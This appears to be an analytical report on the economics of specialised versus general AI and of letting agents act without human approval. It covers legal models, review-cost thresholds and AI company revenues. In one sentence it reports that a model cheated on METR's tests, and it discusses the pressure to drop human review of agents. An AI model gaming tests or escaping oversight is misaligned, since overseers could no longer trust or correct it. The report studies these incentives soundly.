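Harvey, which specialises in legal AI, changed its approach as general models improved. In 2024, it reported that its own models produced 74% of a finished, expert-quality piece of legal work on its BigLaw Bench test, ahead of the leading general models. By May 2025, less than a year later, Harvey (2025) reported that seven models could beat that original system once its engineers had built them into the product. Harvey added models from Google and Anthropic to the OpenAI models it already used. Digital Watch's *Harvey adds Google and Anthropic AI* reports that the company now planned to fine-tune other companies' models instead of building its own.

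Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that general models' scores on Harvey's test rose from about 60% for the GPT-4o generation to 90% for the GPT-5 generation. Anyone who rented a newer general model could soon get most of what Harvey had gained by specialising in 2024. A specialised system may therefore have only about a year to handle enough queries to justify building it. General models go out of date just as fast, but their developers can spread the cost of replacing them over far more customers.

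In August 2026, Harvey moved back towards specialisation when it announced Tenet, a legal model made by further training Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot publishes Kimi K3's trained parameters, so other companies can run the model on their own computers and change it. Harvey trained Tenet by reinforcement learning on about 1,750 simulated legal jobs. Each job began with a request, averaging about 50 words, of the kind a partner might give a junior lawyer, and the model had to find what was relevant in the client's files. Tenet is therefore narrower than a chatbot but still accepts open-ended instructions.

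Harvey's test of long legal jobs counts a job as complete only if it meets every criterion. Tenet completed almost twice as many jobs as Kimi K3, a rise of nine percentage points, which implies that it still failed about four in five. Harvey also reports gains on tests by other companies that it hadn't used in training. On one of them, it ran Tenet in its own software and compared the result with published scores for other models. That software alone raised Kimi K3's score from 58.8% to 67.5%, so the comparison favours Tenet.

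The cost results fit the prediction about heavy use more closely. Harvey sells a tool that extracts the same information from up to 10,000 documents at a time and puts it into a table. It trained a separate model for this job, and that model gave better answers and citations than the strongest alternatives at about a tenth of the cost per table cell. Harvey took these measurements itself, on a research preview, but this is the kind of job for which the cost model predicts a specialised system.

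The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* gives the commercial reason for Tenet. Harvey owes money to a potential rival every time its product calls another company's model, and the article describes owning the model as a way to turn that variable cost into a fixed one. Owning Tenet avoids the supplier's profit margin, but part of the cost still varies with use because Harvey has to pay for computing whenever a customer uses the model. Harvey may also have to pay for the base model, since Moonshot's licence requires a separate agreement with companies that sell access to it and have more than $20 million in yearly revenue.

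### Specialising a model that someone else paid for

Thomson Reuters, a company that sells legal, tax and news information, has taken the same route and published more of its costs. *Thomson*, by Chen, Parker and colleagues, reports that a team of at most 36 engineers and scientists retrained an open-weight Qwen model in three months. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $450,000. The total, including staff, experts and reusable research, was about $40 million. Training again with the same tools would cost closer to $450,000, while starting from nothing would cost closer to $40 million.

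Their tests allow a comparison with the original Qwen model and with two general models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3:

| Average score (%) | Thomson | Original Qwen model | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 78.4 | 73.3 | 78.3 | 76.1 |
| Tax | 85.1 | 81.9 | 86.3 | 86.7 |
| Following instructions | 91.4 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 85.8 |
| Coding | 39.9 | 43.9 | 57.4 | 66.8 |
| All tests | 78.5 | 73.0 | 79.5 | 75.7 |

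The retraining improved the model's performance in law and tax, which the company had targeted. It also made the model better at following instructions in general, which is some evidence that skills transfer from specialised work to other tasks. But its coding got worse, and it only matched Opus 4.8 in law and trailed both general models in tax. Expert judges were more favourable, preferring the model's answers 54% to 64% of the time in legal comparisons with five rival models. Thomson, which built the model, reported all of these results.

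Open-weight models lower the cost of specialising, because a specialised developer no longer has to pay for everything its system can do. If they reduced S from $5 million to $1 million in the invented example, a general system would need 1,250 tasks to break even instead of 209, and a task would need only 80 million queries to justify specialising. This lowers a company's incentive to pay F itself, since it could build on a model that another company has paid for. General models are still needed, though, because Tenet and Thomson both depend on someone having trained one.

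### The industrial case for specialisation

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that enthusiasm for general AI has hidden the industrial value of specialised systems. They define generality by the number of tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform. A system can therefore be very complex inside and still count as specialised, just as a large firm can employ accountants, lawyers and salespeople to deliver one product.

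El-Mhamdi and colleagues draw part of their argument for specialisation from economics. In Adam Smith's pin factory, workers who each handled a few of the eighteen steps made far more pins than people who each made whole pins alone. Under David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, even a less productive country contributes most by concentrating on what it does relatively well. El-Mhamdi and colleagues think these arguments apply even better to machines than to people, because an algorithm doesn't get bored repeating one operation.

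But some of the reasons for dividing human labour don't apply to machines. A person takes years to learn a second profession and can practise only one at a time, whereas a company can copy a general model and have the copies do different jobs at once. Comparative advantage still matters when computing is scarce, since a chip running a large model on an easy task is unavailable for a hard one. Smith also observed that the size of the market limits specialisation. The cost model gives a similar result, since a task needs enough queries to justify a system of its own.

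El-Mhamdi and colleagues make a stronger argument from engineering. Engineers divide complicated software into modules so that they can test, repair and replace each one separately. They can also limit each module's access to other systems. A module that only extracts dates from invoices needs no internet access, so an attacker who takes control of it can do little harm. A general system has no such natural limit on the access it needs, and its developer can't test it on every task it may be given. The researchers add that training on large, varied datasets makes false or private material harder to detect, and that accepting longer inputs gives attackers more scope to write prompts that get around a model's restrictions.

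These differences cost money through security work, testing and the loss of customers who need guarantees. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give good reasons to expect this cost but don't estimate it, so their paper can't be used to compare it with the savings from a shared model. They also recognise that some of the most useful tasks, including translation and drafting emails, are very hard to specify, partly because users may disagree about what they want. For such tasks they propose specifying who gets to decide how the system behaves. That might make a general system more accountable, but it wouldn't give a company a set of clearly defined products to sell instead. Specialisation has the clearest advantages when customers can say in advance what they want, which is also when open-ended instructions are least useful.

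### Small models inside agents

An agent can take open-ended requests from customers even if most of its internal steps are routine. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by Peter Belcak and other researchers at the chip company Nvidia, argues that small models should handle most of these steps. It defines a small model as one that can run fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

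An agent's software repeatedly calls its language model for narrow tasks, such as writing a tool command in an exact format or summarising one file. A large general model can do these, but most of its ability goes unused, and an occasional answer in the wrong format can stop the program. Belcak and colleagues say that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion, and that fine-tuning it takes a few hours on a few chips. They propose that companies start with a large general model and record its calls to find out which specialised models are worth building. The companies would then remove private data from the records, group similar requests, and train a small model for each common group on 10,000 to 100,000 examples.

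They examined three open-source agents and estimated that small models could take over 40%, 60% and 70% of the calls. These are judgements about the software, since Belcak and colleagues did not replace the calls and measure what happened. The savings would also be smaller than the ratio of 10 to 30 suggests. If small models take over a share r of equally expensive calls and cost 1/k as much, the new bill as a fraction of the old one is:

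(1 − r) + r/k

With the paper's ranges, the bill would fall by 36% to 68%. The calls left to the large model soon account for most of the cost, and they are likely to be the longest, such as planning the job and working out what went wrong.

One serious objection that Belcak and colleagues discuss is that larger models of the same generation understand language better and so do even narrow tasks better. They reply that fine-tuning can close the gap on a given task, that a small model can use more reasoning steps, and that an agent breaks its work into pieces too simple to need broad understanding. The last reply depends on the agent dividing the work correctly. Agents already tend to miss instructions and new messages on long jobs, and a small model given only one piece of the job may have no chance of noticing them.

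The other objection is that a company can run one popular model more efficiently than many small ones. Chips cost money even when idle, and a general model can keep them busy with requests of every kind. Suppose a small model is 20 times cheaper to run at full capacity. If its chips are busy 4% of the time and the general model's are busy 80% of the time, the two cost the same per request. Belcak and colleagues accept that the question remains open and that the answer depends on the case. They expect better scheduling software to help by letting many small models share the same chips. Harvey's table tool suggests that they are right about at least some heavily used steps, but neither that result nor their own estimates show that small models can do most of an agent's work.

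### Would customers notice the difference?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, written before large language models dominated the field, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) proposed an ambitious alternative to a single general system, which he called Comprehensive AI Services. Shah's (2019) summary describes a growing collection of specialised services, each for a bounded task such as translating a language or diagnosing a disease. AI would increasingly carry out the research and development that produces new services, so the collection could eventually cover everything a single general system might do. Agents would be optional, and Drexler describes them as "a class of service-providing products" (quoted in the reference entry *Comprehensive AI Services*).

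If Drexler was right, a company could sell very broad ability without building any one system that has it. It could add services as customers asked for them and drop unprofitable ones, and it would never have to risk a billion dollars at once.

In practice, companies trained one broad model and adapted it instead of training a separate model for each service, and the same chatbot now translates and answers medical questions. The cost model suggests this happened because *a* turned out to be far smaller than *S* for a great many tasks. The shared model was often better as well. Four years after his original report, Drexler wrote in *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years* that language models had diverged far from anything he anticipated, but that his abstract model still fitted reality quite well.

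Harvey's product supports that view to some extent. It divides a lawyer's request into smaller tasks, chooses a model for each and combines the results. The lawyer may not care how many models did the work, as long as it is correct, arrives on time and comes from a company she can hold responsible. Similarly, a traveller who asks for a trip wants the bookings and doesn't care how many models made them. Customers value being able to make one open request, so the developer can use whatever combination of models fulfils it most cheaply and change that combination without telling them. A collection of services behind one text box is also a general system by El-Mhamdi and colleagues' definition, because users can ask it for many things.

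This makes the choice between one model and many less important commercially, but it doesn't remove the need for a general model. Some part of the system has to interpret the request, notice what the user has left out and decide which services to call. To do this well, it needs some understanding of every field the request might involve. When no suitable service exists, the system must either fall back on a general model or turn the customer away. Each handover can also lose information or introduce another error, and errors compound over a long job. A single model makes mistakes too, but it can take the whole request into account throughout the job.

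Specialised products also face pressure to become broader. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) discusses an early version of Drexler's view alongside a worry raised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Gwern. They worried that developers, especially competing ones, would have too strong an incentive to give specialised tools more general abilities. They also worried that those tools might start to act on their own, but cost alone is enough reason to make them broader. Once a company has a customer and a capable model, the next related task costs it a instead of S. Harvey plans to cover more areas of law and more jurisdictions, and to add new generalist models.

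## Why let the system act instead of only giving advice?

A company with a general model can sell it as an adviser or let it act, and the software that lets it act costs little compared with the model. Customers may pay more for a finished job than for a plan, but a system that acts can also do more damage. Researchers debated this choice years before anyone could sell a general-purpose agent. They were mostly worried about safety, but their arguments also cover much of the commercial case.

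### Tools, oracles and genies

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed tool AI as a safer alternative to agents. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes the proposal at length and disputes it. Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings, ask for another route or ignore the advice.

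Karnofsky thought that a tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve some aim. The tool then shows a person that action, with its likely results and the alternatives, whereas the agent carries it out. He believed programmers could separate calculating an action from carrying it out in nearly all modern software, so even a very powerful AI could remain a tool and be extremely useful.

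If Karnofsky was right, an adviser can be as clever as an agent. But the same separation between planning and acting makes it easy to turn an adviser into an agent. A developer whose system already plans good trips only has to connect it to a booking service. Karnofsky's argument therefore shows that companies could stop at advice, but doesn't give them a commercial reason to.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared four kinds of system in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign pursues broad aims in the world without waiting for commands. A tool, as in Karnofsky's proposal, is more like ordinary software and has no goals of its own. Most commercial agents resemble genies because they take a request, work on it and stop.

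Bostrom doubted that limiting a powerful system to answering questions would make it safe. Some answers are easy to check even when they are hard to find, such as the solution to a puzzle, but others might mislead a person in ways she can't detect. A tool that searches widely for a way to meet a target may also find a plan that meets it but causes harm she never considered.

Gwern adds that the more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers before acting on them. A driver who follows every direction from her phone approves each turn without checking it. Such approval takes time and gives little protection, so customers have less reason to pay for it.

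### How much time does approval cost?

Gwern first claims that agents are worth more because they can act faster than a person can approve. He relies on Amdahl's law, a computing rule about the limits of speeding up one part of a process. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, even an instant program could at most double the speed.

Suppose a job takes ten hours, one of which a manager spends reviewing and approving the result. If AI does the other nine hours of work s times faster, then:

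total time in hours = 1 + 9/s

| Speed of the AI on the nine hours of work | Total time with approval | Total time without approval | Speed-up from dropping approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a person | 10 hours | 9 hours | 1.1 times |
| 3 times faster | 4 hours | 3 hours | 1.3 times |
| 9 times faster | 2 hours | 1 hour | 2 times |
| 90 times faster | 1 hour 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 11 times |

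Suppose a job takes ten hours, including one hour for a person to approve the work. Even if AI did the other nine hours of work instantly and perfectly, the job would still take an hour, so it would be only ten times faster. Removing the approval step saves 10% of the time when the AI works at human speed, but more than 90% when it works 90 times faster. The incentive to remove the person therefore grows as AI gets faster, even if she reviews the work as well as ever.

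How much a delay for human approval matters depends on the customer. A trading firm can lose money in milliseconds, while a company preparing its annual report may not mind waiting until the next morning. A manager might approve the plan at the start, or check only the parts where mistakes would be expensive. She can also review one job while agents work on others, so the delay on each job matters less. But if every review takes an hour, she can approve only about eight jobs a day, however many the agents finish.

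Gwern also argues that keeping people involved eventually makes the results worse. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, players were increasingly losing through human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. He points out that human error now causes most airline accidents.

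The chess example is convincing, but chess has fixed rules and the programs had become much stronger than their human partners. The accident figures are weaker evidence because they don't count the accidents that pilots prevented. In office work, agents still make many mistakes, so a competent reviewer can still catch many of them.

Gwern argues more broadly that customers want results. A traveller, for example, wants to arrive, and directions are useful only because she still has to drive. Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the economic pressure to adopt them to remain.

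### Does acting make a system more capable?

Gwern's second claim is that agents become more capable than tools, even at giving advice. His simplest argument is that an agent can always choose to only answer, so it can do at least as well as a tool, and better when acting helps. This assumes that the agent has learnt when not to act, but agents tested on *OSWorld 2.0* tended to guess when they should have asked the user.

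His examples from statistics are better evidence. Researchers who examine a trial's results as they arrive can sometimes stop after a fraction of the participants that a fixed-size trial would need. When estimating several quantities, they can take more measurements of those that turn out to be difficult, which can improve on dividing the measurements equally by 50% or more. A neural network can similarly concentrate its computation on the relevant parts of an input, select the examples it learns from, or spend longer on a hard question.

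But few of these choices require permission to spend money or change a customer's records. A research assistant could search the web for an hour, run calculations, abandon unpromising ideas and hand over a report. It would work like an agent but affect the world only through its advice. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) also argues that planning can help systems that only make predictions or provide information, since they may need to decide what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to pursue.

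Gwern's second claim is therefore a good reason to let a system choose its own steps, which it must do anyway to follow open-ended instructions, but a much weaker reason to let it make a payment without asking.

Letting a system act makes sense when it needs to learn from the consequences. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) reports that YouTube, Spotify and Meta have all used reinforcement learning in recommendation systems on their live products. Such a system can choose what to show, observe the response and adjust its later choices. A person couldn't approve every recommendation, and a single bad one does the company almost no harm. A system that books surgery or transfers money can't experiment as freely because its mistakes could do much more harm.

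### Three routes to systems that plan

Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect developers to build systems that plan. The systems he considers would outperform the best people at tasks such as scientific research or business strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining or losing power would affect those plans.

The first reason, and the one he gives the most weight, is that many valuable tasks seem to need planning. To create and sell a profitable product, someone has to predict the results of different actions and choose between them. Many smaller parts of the job, such as gathering information and managing a budget, require the same kind of planning.

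The second reason is that planners may be the cheapest systems to train. Many useful tasks have too little data for developers to automate them one at a time, so a developer might do better to train one planner with a broad understanding of the world and then adapt it to each task.

Third, planning may emerge without anyone asking for it. A developer might train a system only to predict text, and the system might learn to plan internally because this improves its predictions. The developer might not be able to tell that the system is planning.

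Only the first reason depends on what customers want, but Carlsmith counts the others as incentives too. In his example, the cheapest way to make tables is from flammable wood, so manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables even if customers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. Similarly, a developer may build a system that plans because one that doesn't plan would cost more to build.

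In April 2021, Carlsmith estimated a 65% chance that such systems would be possible and affordable to build by 2070. If they were, he gave an 80% chance of strong incentives to build them, which makes the chance of both 52%. He called the numbers subjective and unstable, and noted in May 2022 that his estimates had shifted.

Most of Carlsmith's 20% doubt comes from the possibility that planning and strategic understanding will prove less useful than they seem, perhaps because collections of specialised systems can do the same tasks. He warns that people have often been wrong when they argued that AI must do a task the way humans do. A company might automate its chief executive's long-term planning with one system that proposes plans, another that predicts how much they would earn, and a third that predicts whether human judges would consider them legal and ethical. None of the three would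 pursue earnings by itself, but together they would plan. A person could fill one of these roles, although Carlsmith expects growing pressure to replace her as the other parts become faster.

His 80% covers all three routes and includes demand from governments and armed forces, so it isn't an estimate of the incentive to remove human approval. His definition also lets a system that only answers questions count as a planner. The 80% is therefore better evidence that he expected planning to be valuable than that he expected companies to let planners act alone.

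Chan and colleagues make a more directly commercial argument. They call a system more agentic the less its instructions specify the method, the more directly its actions affect the world, the more consistently it pursues a measurable goal, and the further ahead it plans. The first two properties are close to what this report calls openness and autonomy.

Companies that use more agentic systems will probably make more profit, for two reasons. Such systems need less human labour, which makes each task cheaper. They can also search a wider range of solutions, so they may find one that no person would have thought of. AlphaGo did this in its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, when it played a move that seemed confusing at first but contributed to its victory.

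Cutting labour saves money overall only if the saving exceeds the cost of the mistakes that people would have caught. A wider search is most valuable when the goal is precise, as it is in Go. In other work the same freedom can be a problem, as when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests. Chan and colleagues recognise that failures may discourage companies from using agents, but they think hype and heavy investment will usually outweigh this.

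### When does it pay to stop checking?

Let p be the probability that an agent does a job correctly, r the cost of reviewing it, and L the loss from an error that nobody catches. Suppose, to begin with, that review catches every error and that correcting one costs nothing extra. A company that reviews every job pays r each time. A company that reviews none loses (1 − p)L per job on average. Dropping review pays when:

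(1 − p)L < r, or equivalently p > 1 − r/L

If review costs $50 and an uncaught error costs $1,000, the agent must be more than 95% reliable. The threshold changes quickly with both figures:

| Loss from an uncaught error | Reliability needed to drop a $50 review | Reliability needed to drop a $5 review |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50% | 95% |
| $1,000 | 95% | 99.5% |
| $10,000 | 99.5% | 99.95% |
| $100,000 | 99.95% | 99.995% |

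Cheaper review raises the threshold, so a developer who makes an agent's work easier to check also gives customers a reason to keep checking it. Delay lowers the threshold. If waiting for the reviewer costs another $50, review effectively costs $100 and the threshold falls from 95% to 90%.

Real reviewers also miss things. If they catch only 70% of errors, a $50 review of the $1,000 job is worth dropping once the agent is about 93% reliable. Rare disasters raise that threshold. If one error in a thousand costs an extra $1 million, the average loss per error rises from $1,000 to $2,000, and even with reviewers who catch every error, the agent must be 97.5% reliable before the review is worth dropping. A company that estimates L, the average loss, from its ordinary mistakes may therefore stop checking too early.

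OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded unaided on 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks. At that rate, skipping a $50 review would save money only if a failure cost less than about $77. Reviewing several hours of research might cost far more than $50, but an unnoticed error could also waste days of later work.

In this calculation, L is the loss to whoever decides whether to review. If an agent's mistakes mostly hurt other people and the law doesn't make the company pay for them, the company's L is smaller and it will stop checking the agent's work sooner.

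### Which jobs meet the condition?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of checking AI's work will increasingly limit its value. They expect the cost of automating a task to fall as computing and knowledge grow, while people's time remains scarce. They model the cost of checking as:

cost to verify = expert's pay rate × time until the result is clear / expert's experience

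Some results take much longer to become clear than others. A programmer learns within milliseconds that her code won't compile, while an investor may wait years to find out whether she backed a good company. An experienced expert can often predict the outcome earlier, but she charges more. If her higher pay outweighs the time she saves, checking becomes more expensive.

Catalini and colleagues use this to explain why chat, images and short pieces of code were the first widely adopted uses of generative AI. People could check the output in seconds, so review took little effort relative to the value of the work. Because a person was still checking, the success of these products shows demand for general-purpose AI that is easy to supervise, but it is much weaker evidence of demand for agents that nobody supervises.

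For some jobs, a system doesn't have to be very reliable to act without review, because its mistakes do little harm. If an agent that sorts holiday photos puts a few in the wrong folder, its owner would spend less time fixing those errors than checking every photo. Choosing the next video to play is similar.

Skipping review can also save money when review is expensive. Suppose an agent writes a five-year business strategy, a proper review costs $20,000, and a hidden error would cost the company $100,000. Skipping the review saves money on average once the agent is more than 80% reliable, even though up to one strategy in five would contain such an error. Catalini and colleagues use the term "Runaway Risk Zone" for tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. They argue that companies can profit from using unchecked agents for these tasks while other people bear much of the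 risk.

Software can also take over the checking. If a program can test an agent's code reliably, the company can test every version for almost nothing and send a person only the failures. Automatic checking is harder when the user hasn't said exactly what she wants. The company could use another AI model to judge such work, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the two models may have the same blind spots. If so, the second model would make the company more confident without catching many more mistakes.

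They also expect good reviewers to become harder to find. Junior lawyers and programmers learn to recognise mistakes by doing routine work, so companies that give this work to agents will train fewer experts. That would raise r and, by the calculation above, lower the reliability at which companies stop checking.

Catalini and colleagues contrast their model with one by Ajay Agrawal and his co-authors, in which flexible human judgement becomes more valuable as AI tools improve, making full automation less likely. The two groups disagree partly about whether AI will learn to exercise that judgement itself. Catalini and colleagues offer a theory and don't measure checking costs across real jobs, so they can suggest which tasks companies will stop reviewing, but not how many.

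### Tools and agents across a whole economy

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, estimates how much more an economy might gain from agents than from tools. It compares two extreme scenarios between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI helps people but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI systems can do people's jobs without supervision, and companies can create more of them by buying more computing power.

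The model calculates economic output from workers, machines and technology. In Tool World, a researcher with AI produces between 1.1 and 1.9 times as many ideas as one without it. In Agent World, each agent can replace between one and ten workers, and agents can also do research. Because many of these figures are highly uncertain, Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values.

| Scenario | Average yearly growth | Median yearly growth |
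|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

On average, Agent World's economy was about 3.6 times the size of Tool World's by 2045, though a few runs with explosive growth pull this average up. If each economy grew at its median rate for 20 years, Agent World's would end up about 1.7 times as large. In about 2% of runs, Tool World grew faster because Agent World had inefficient agents and too little computing power.

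Much of the gap follows from how Sytsma set up the scenarios. The number of people limits growth in Tool World, and Agent World removes that limit. Sytsma also assumes that tools speed up research but don't directly make other workers more productive, so a lawyer who drafts contracts twice as fast adds nothing to growth in the model. This may partly explain why tools raise growth by only 0.2 percentage points a year.

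In the Agent World scenario, there are no safety failures, moving to the new economy costs nothing, and agents are perfect substitutes for people. Sytsma acknowledges that studies of current AI suggest it complements human workers instead. The best predictor of the gap between the scenarios is how many agents a given amount of computing power can support, and his values for this number differ by a factor of a thousand.

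The two scenarios differ in generality as well as autonomy. Tool World has narrow, specialised systems, while Agent World may have AI that matches people across all cognitive work. The study therefore can't show how much of the gain comes from letting a system act and how much from making it general. Neither scenario includes a very capable general adviser, the most relevant alternative for a company deciding whether to sell an agent.

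A company also can't use growth to predict its profit, because competition could pass most of the gain to customers through lower prices. But the study suggests that autonomous AI could produce a very large total gain if it worked safely, which gives companies a reason to try for a share.

Sytsma also calculates that giving up that gain would be justified if Tool World offered other benefits, such as greater safety, worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's economic output, depending on how much a society dislikes risk. He considers this a fairly modest requirement if the alternative carries a risk of catastrophe. But a society might make that trade when a company wouldn't, because the company would lose the revenue and share the safety with everyone else.

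### Proposals to stop short of agents

Several researchers have argued that AI could be very useful without becoming autonomous. Their proposals affect the commercial case in different ways.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023) that most of a language model's capability comes from learning to predict text. A model can provide intelligence without having aims of its own, just as a forklift provides the strength to lift something while a person decides what to lift. This challenges Gwern's second claim, because it suggests that a system needn't be an agent to become highly capable. Developers have since used more reinforcement learning, so prediction may account for less of the capability of newer systems.

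Even if Barak is right about where capability comes from, customers may still want a system that finishes the job. His argument could strengthen the incentive to build one, because a developer can add the ability to act at relatively little cost if prediction already provides most of the capability. His view therefore weakens one reason to build agents but doesn't remove the commercial incentive.

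Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, proposed a more definite alternative with colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their Scientist AI would develop theories to explain the data it receives and use them to answer questions. It would state how uncertain it was and have no goals to pursue in the world. A scientist could use it to find promising hypotheses and then decide for herself which experiments to run.

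For research, a system that only gives advice could be a serious commercial competitor to an agent, especially where experiments are slow and mistakes are expensive. If a trial takes two years, an hour spent approving it hardly affects the total time. But advice alone wouldn't satisfy a customer who wants someone else to book her trip or process 10,000 invoices.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents, accepting that companies may build them anyway. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and the software would block the action if the risk was too high. Although Scientist AI is partly an alternative to agents, a reliable guardrail would also make agents easier to sell, because it would catch some errors more quickly and cheaply than a human reviewer.

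Aguirre accepts that the incentive is strong but wants governments to override it. He says companies hope to capture a significant fraction of the world's roughly $100 trillion in yearly economic output by automating human labour. That figure is a very generous basis for estimating what they could earn, since wages are only part of output and automated work would probably become cheaper. He would still allow companies to build powerful systems that lack at least one of three properties: high autonomy, broad generality, and intelligence at or above the level of the best people.

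He proposes legal limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, with controls built into the chips. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be liable for any harm they cause, even if they hadn't been careless, while developers of more limited ones would have some legal protection. The most capable systems would also have to meet strict safety requirements before anyone could develop or release them.

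These measures would change what is profitable. Liability would increase the developer's expected losses, and safety requirements would add to its fixed costs. A limit on computing power could prevent the developer from building the system at all. Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the limits because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. He also argues that tool AI could still produce large benefits in medicine, science and education. If so, society would lose less from the restrictions than one might expect from the potential profits of agents. Companies would still have a reason to build agents wherever the law allowed it.

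## What do customers pay for?

Customers already spend tens of billions of dollars a year on general-purpose AI, but a company deciding what to build needs to know what they are paying for. Customers might want a system that can do many kinds of task, one that works out the steps for itself, or one they can leave alone for hours. The accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI, together with studies of what people ask for, suggest that businesses and consumers want different things.

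### Revenue and run rates

Anthropic's figures are the more reliable of the two, because it had to publish them in the prospectus for its share sale. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, and grew more than a hundredfold over the next two years.

| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | −$2.98 billion |
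| 2025 | $4.59 billion | −$8.06 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | −$1.67 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | +$0.97 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | −$0.57 billion |

Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 had little to do with demand. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than long-term capacity, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching scheme. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

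Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). But demand had already far exceeded the company's plans. A November 2025 forecast in The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* put revenue at $15.2 billion for all of 2026, and Anthropic passed that figure by the end of June.

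OpenAI has filed its prospectus confidentially, so outsiders mostly have to rely on run rates. A run rate scales sales from a recent short period up to a full year, so it exceeds the past year's revenue whenever sales are growing. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave a run rate of more than $20 billion for 2025, up from roughly $6 billion a year earlier, according to Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI forecasts revenue to surpass US$280bil by 2030* (2026).

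The later figures come from unnamed people, and they conflict. Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* put the run rate at more than $40 billion in August 2026. At the end of September, Axios reported almost $70 billion, up 70% since the start of the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Revenue Run Rate Nears $50 Billion, Less Than Reported* (2026) then put it at roughly $50 billion.

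The gap most likely comes from a mistake about the starting point. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* explains that investors added 70% to August's $40 billion, which gives $68 billion. If the 70% ran from the start of July, working back from $50 billion gives a lower starting point of about $29 billion. Bloomberg cites another explanation, reported by the Financial Times, that investors were trying to restate OpenAI's sales in the way Anthropic counts its own. Both may have contributed. In October, according to The Paypers, a source told Reuters that OpenAI had given investors a figure of $50 billion and a projection of $70 billion for the end of the year. The best estimate for September is therefore $50 billion, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed it publicly.

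The difference in accounting affects comparisons of the two companies' revenue. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud marketplace, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and records the marketplace's cut as a cost. OpenAI has told investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Those marketplaces provided 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 and kept about 16 cents of each dollar, or roughly 8% of its total revenue. Deducting fees at that rate would lower Anthropic's run rate at the end of July from $65 billion to about $60 billion, still more than OpenAI's in September.

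### Who pays Anthropic?

In 2025, about $3.8 billion of Anthropic's revenue, or 83%, came from customers who pay by usage, and the other $789 million came from subscriptions. These categories don't exactly match businesses and consumers, because a company can buy subscriptions and an individual programmer can pay by usage. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), Anthropic's prospectus gives only indirect evidence that businesses are its biggest source of revenue.

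The indirect evidence is strong, though. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, puts the business share at roughly 80% in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Customers who spend at least $100,000 a year provided $12 billion in the first half of 2026, or 74% of revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO*. These customers, about 11,900 in all, spent an average of about $1 million each in those six months. Relatively few consumers use Claude. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* gives a forecast that 5.4% of American internet users will use it in 2026, against 36.6% for ChatGPT.

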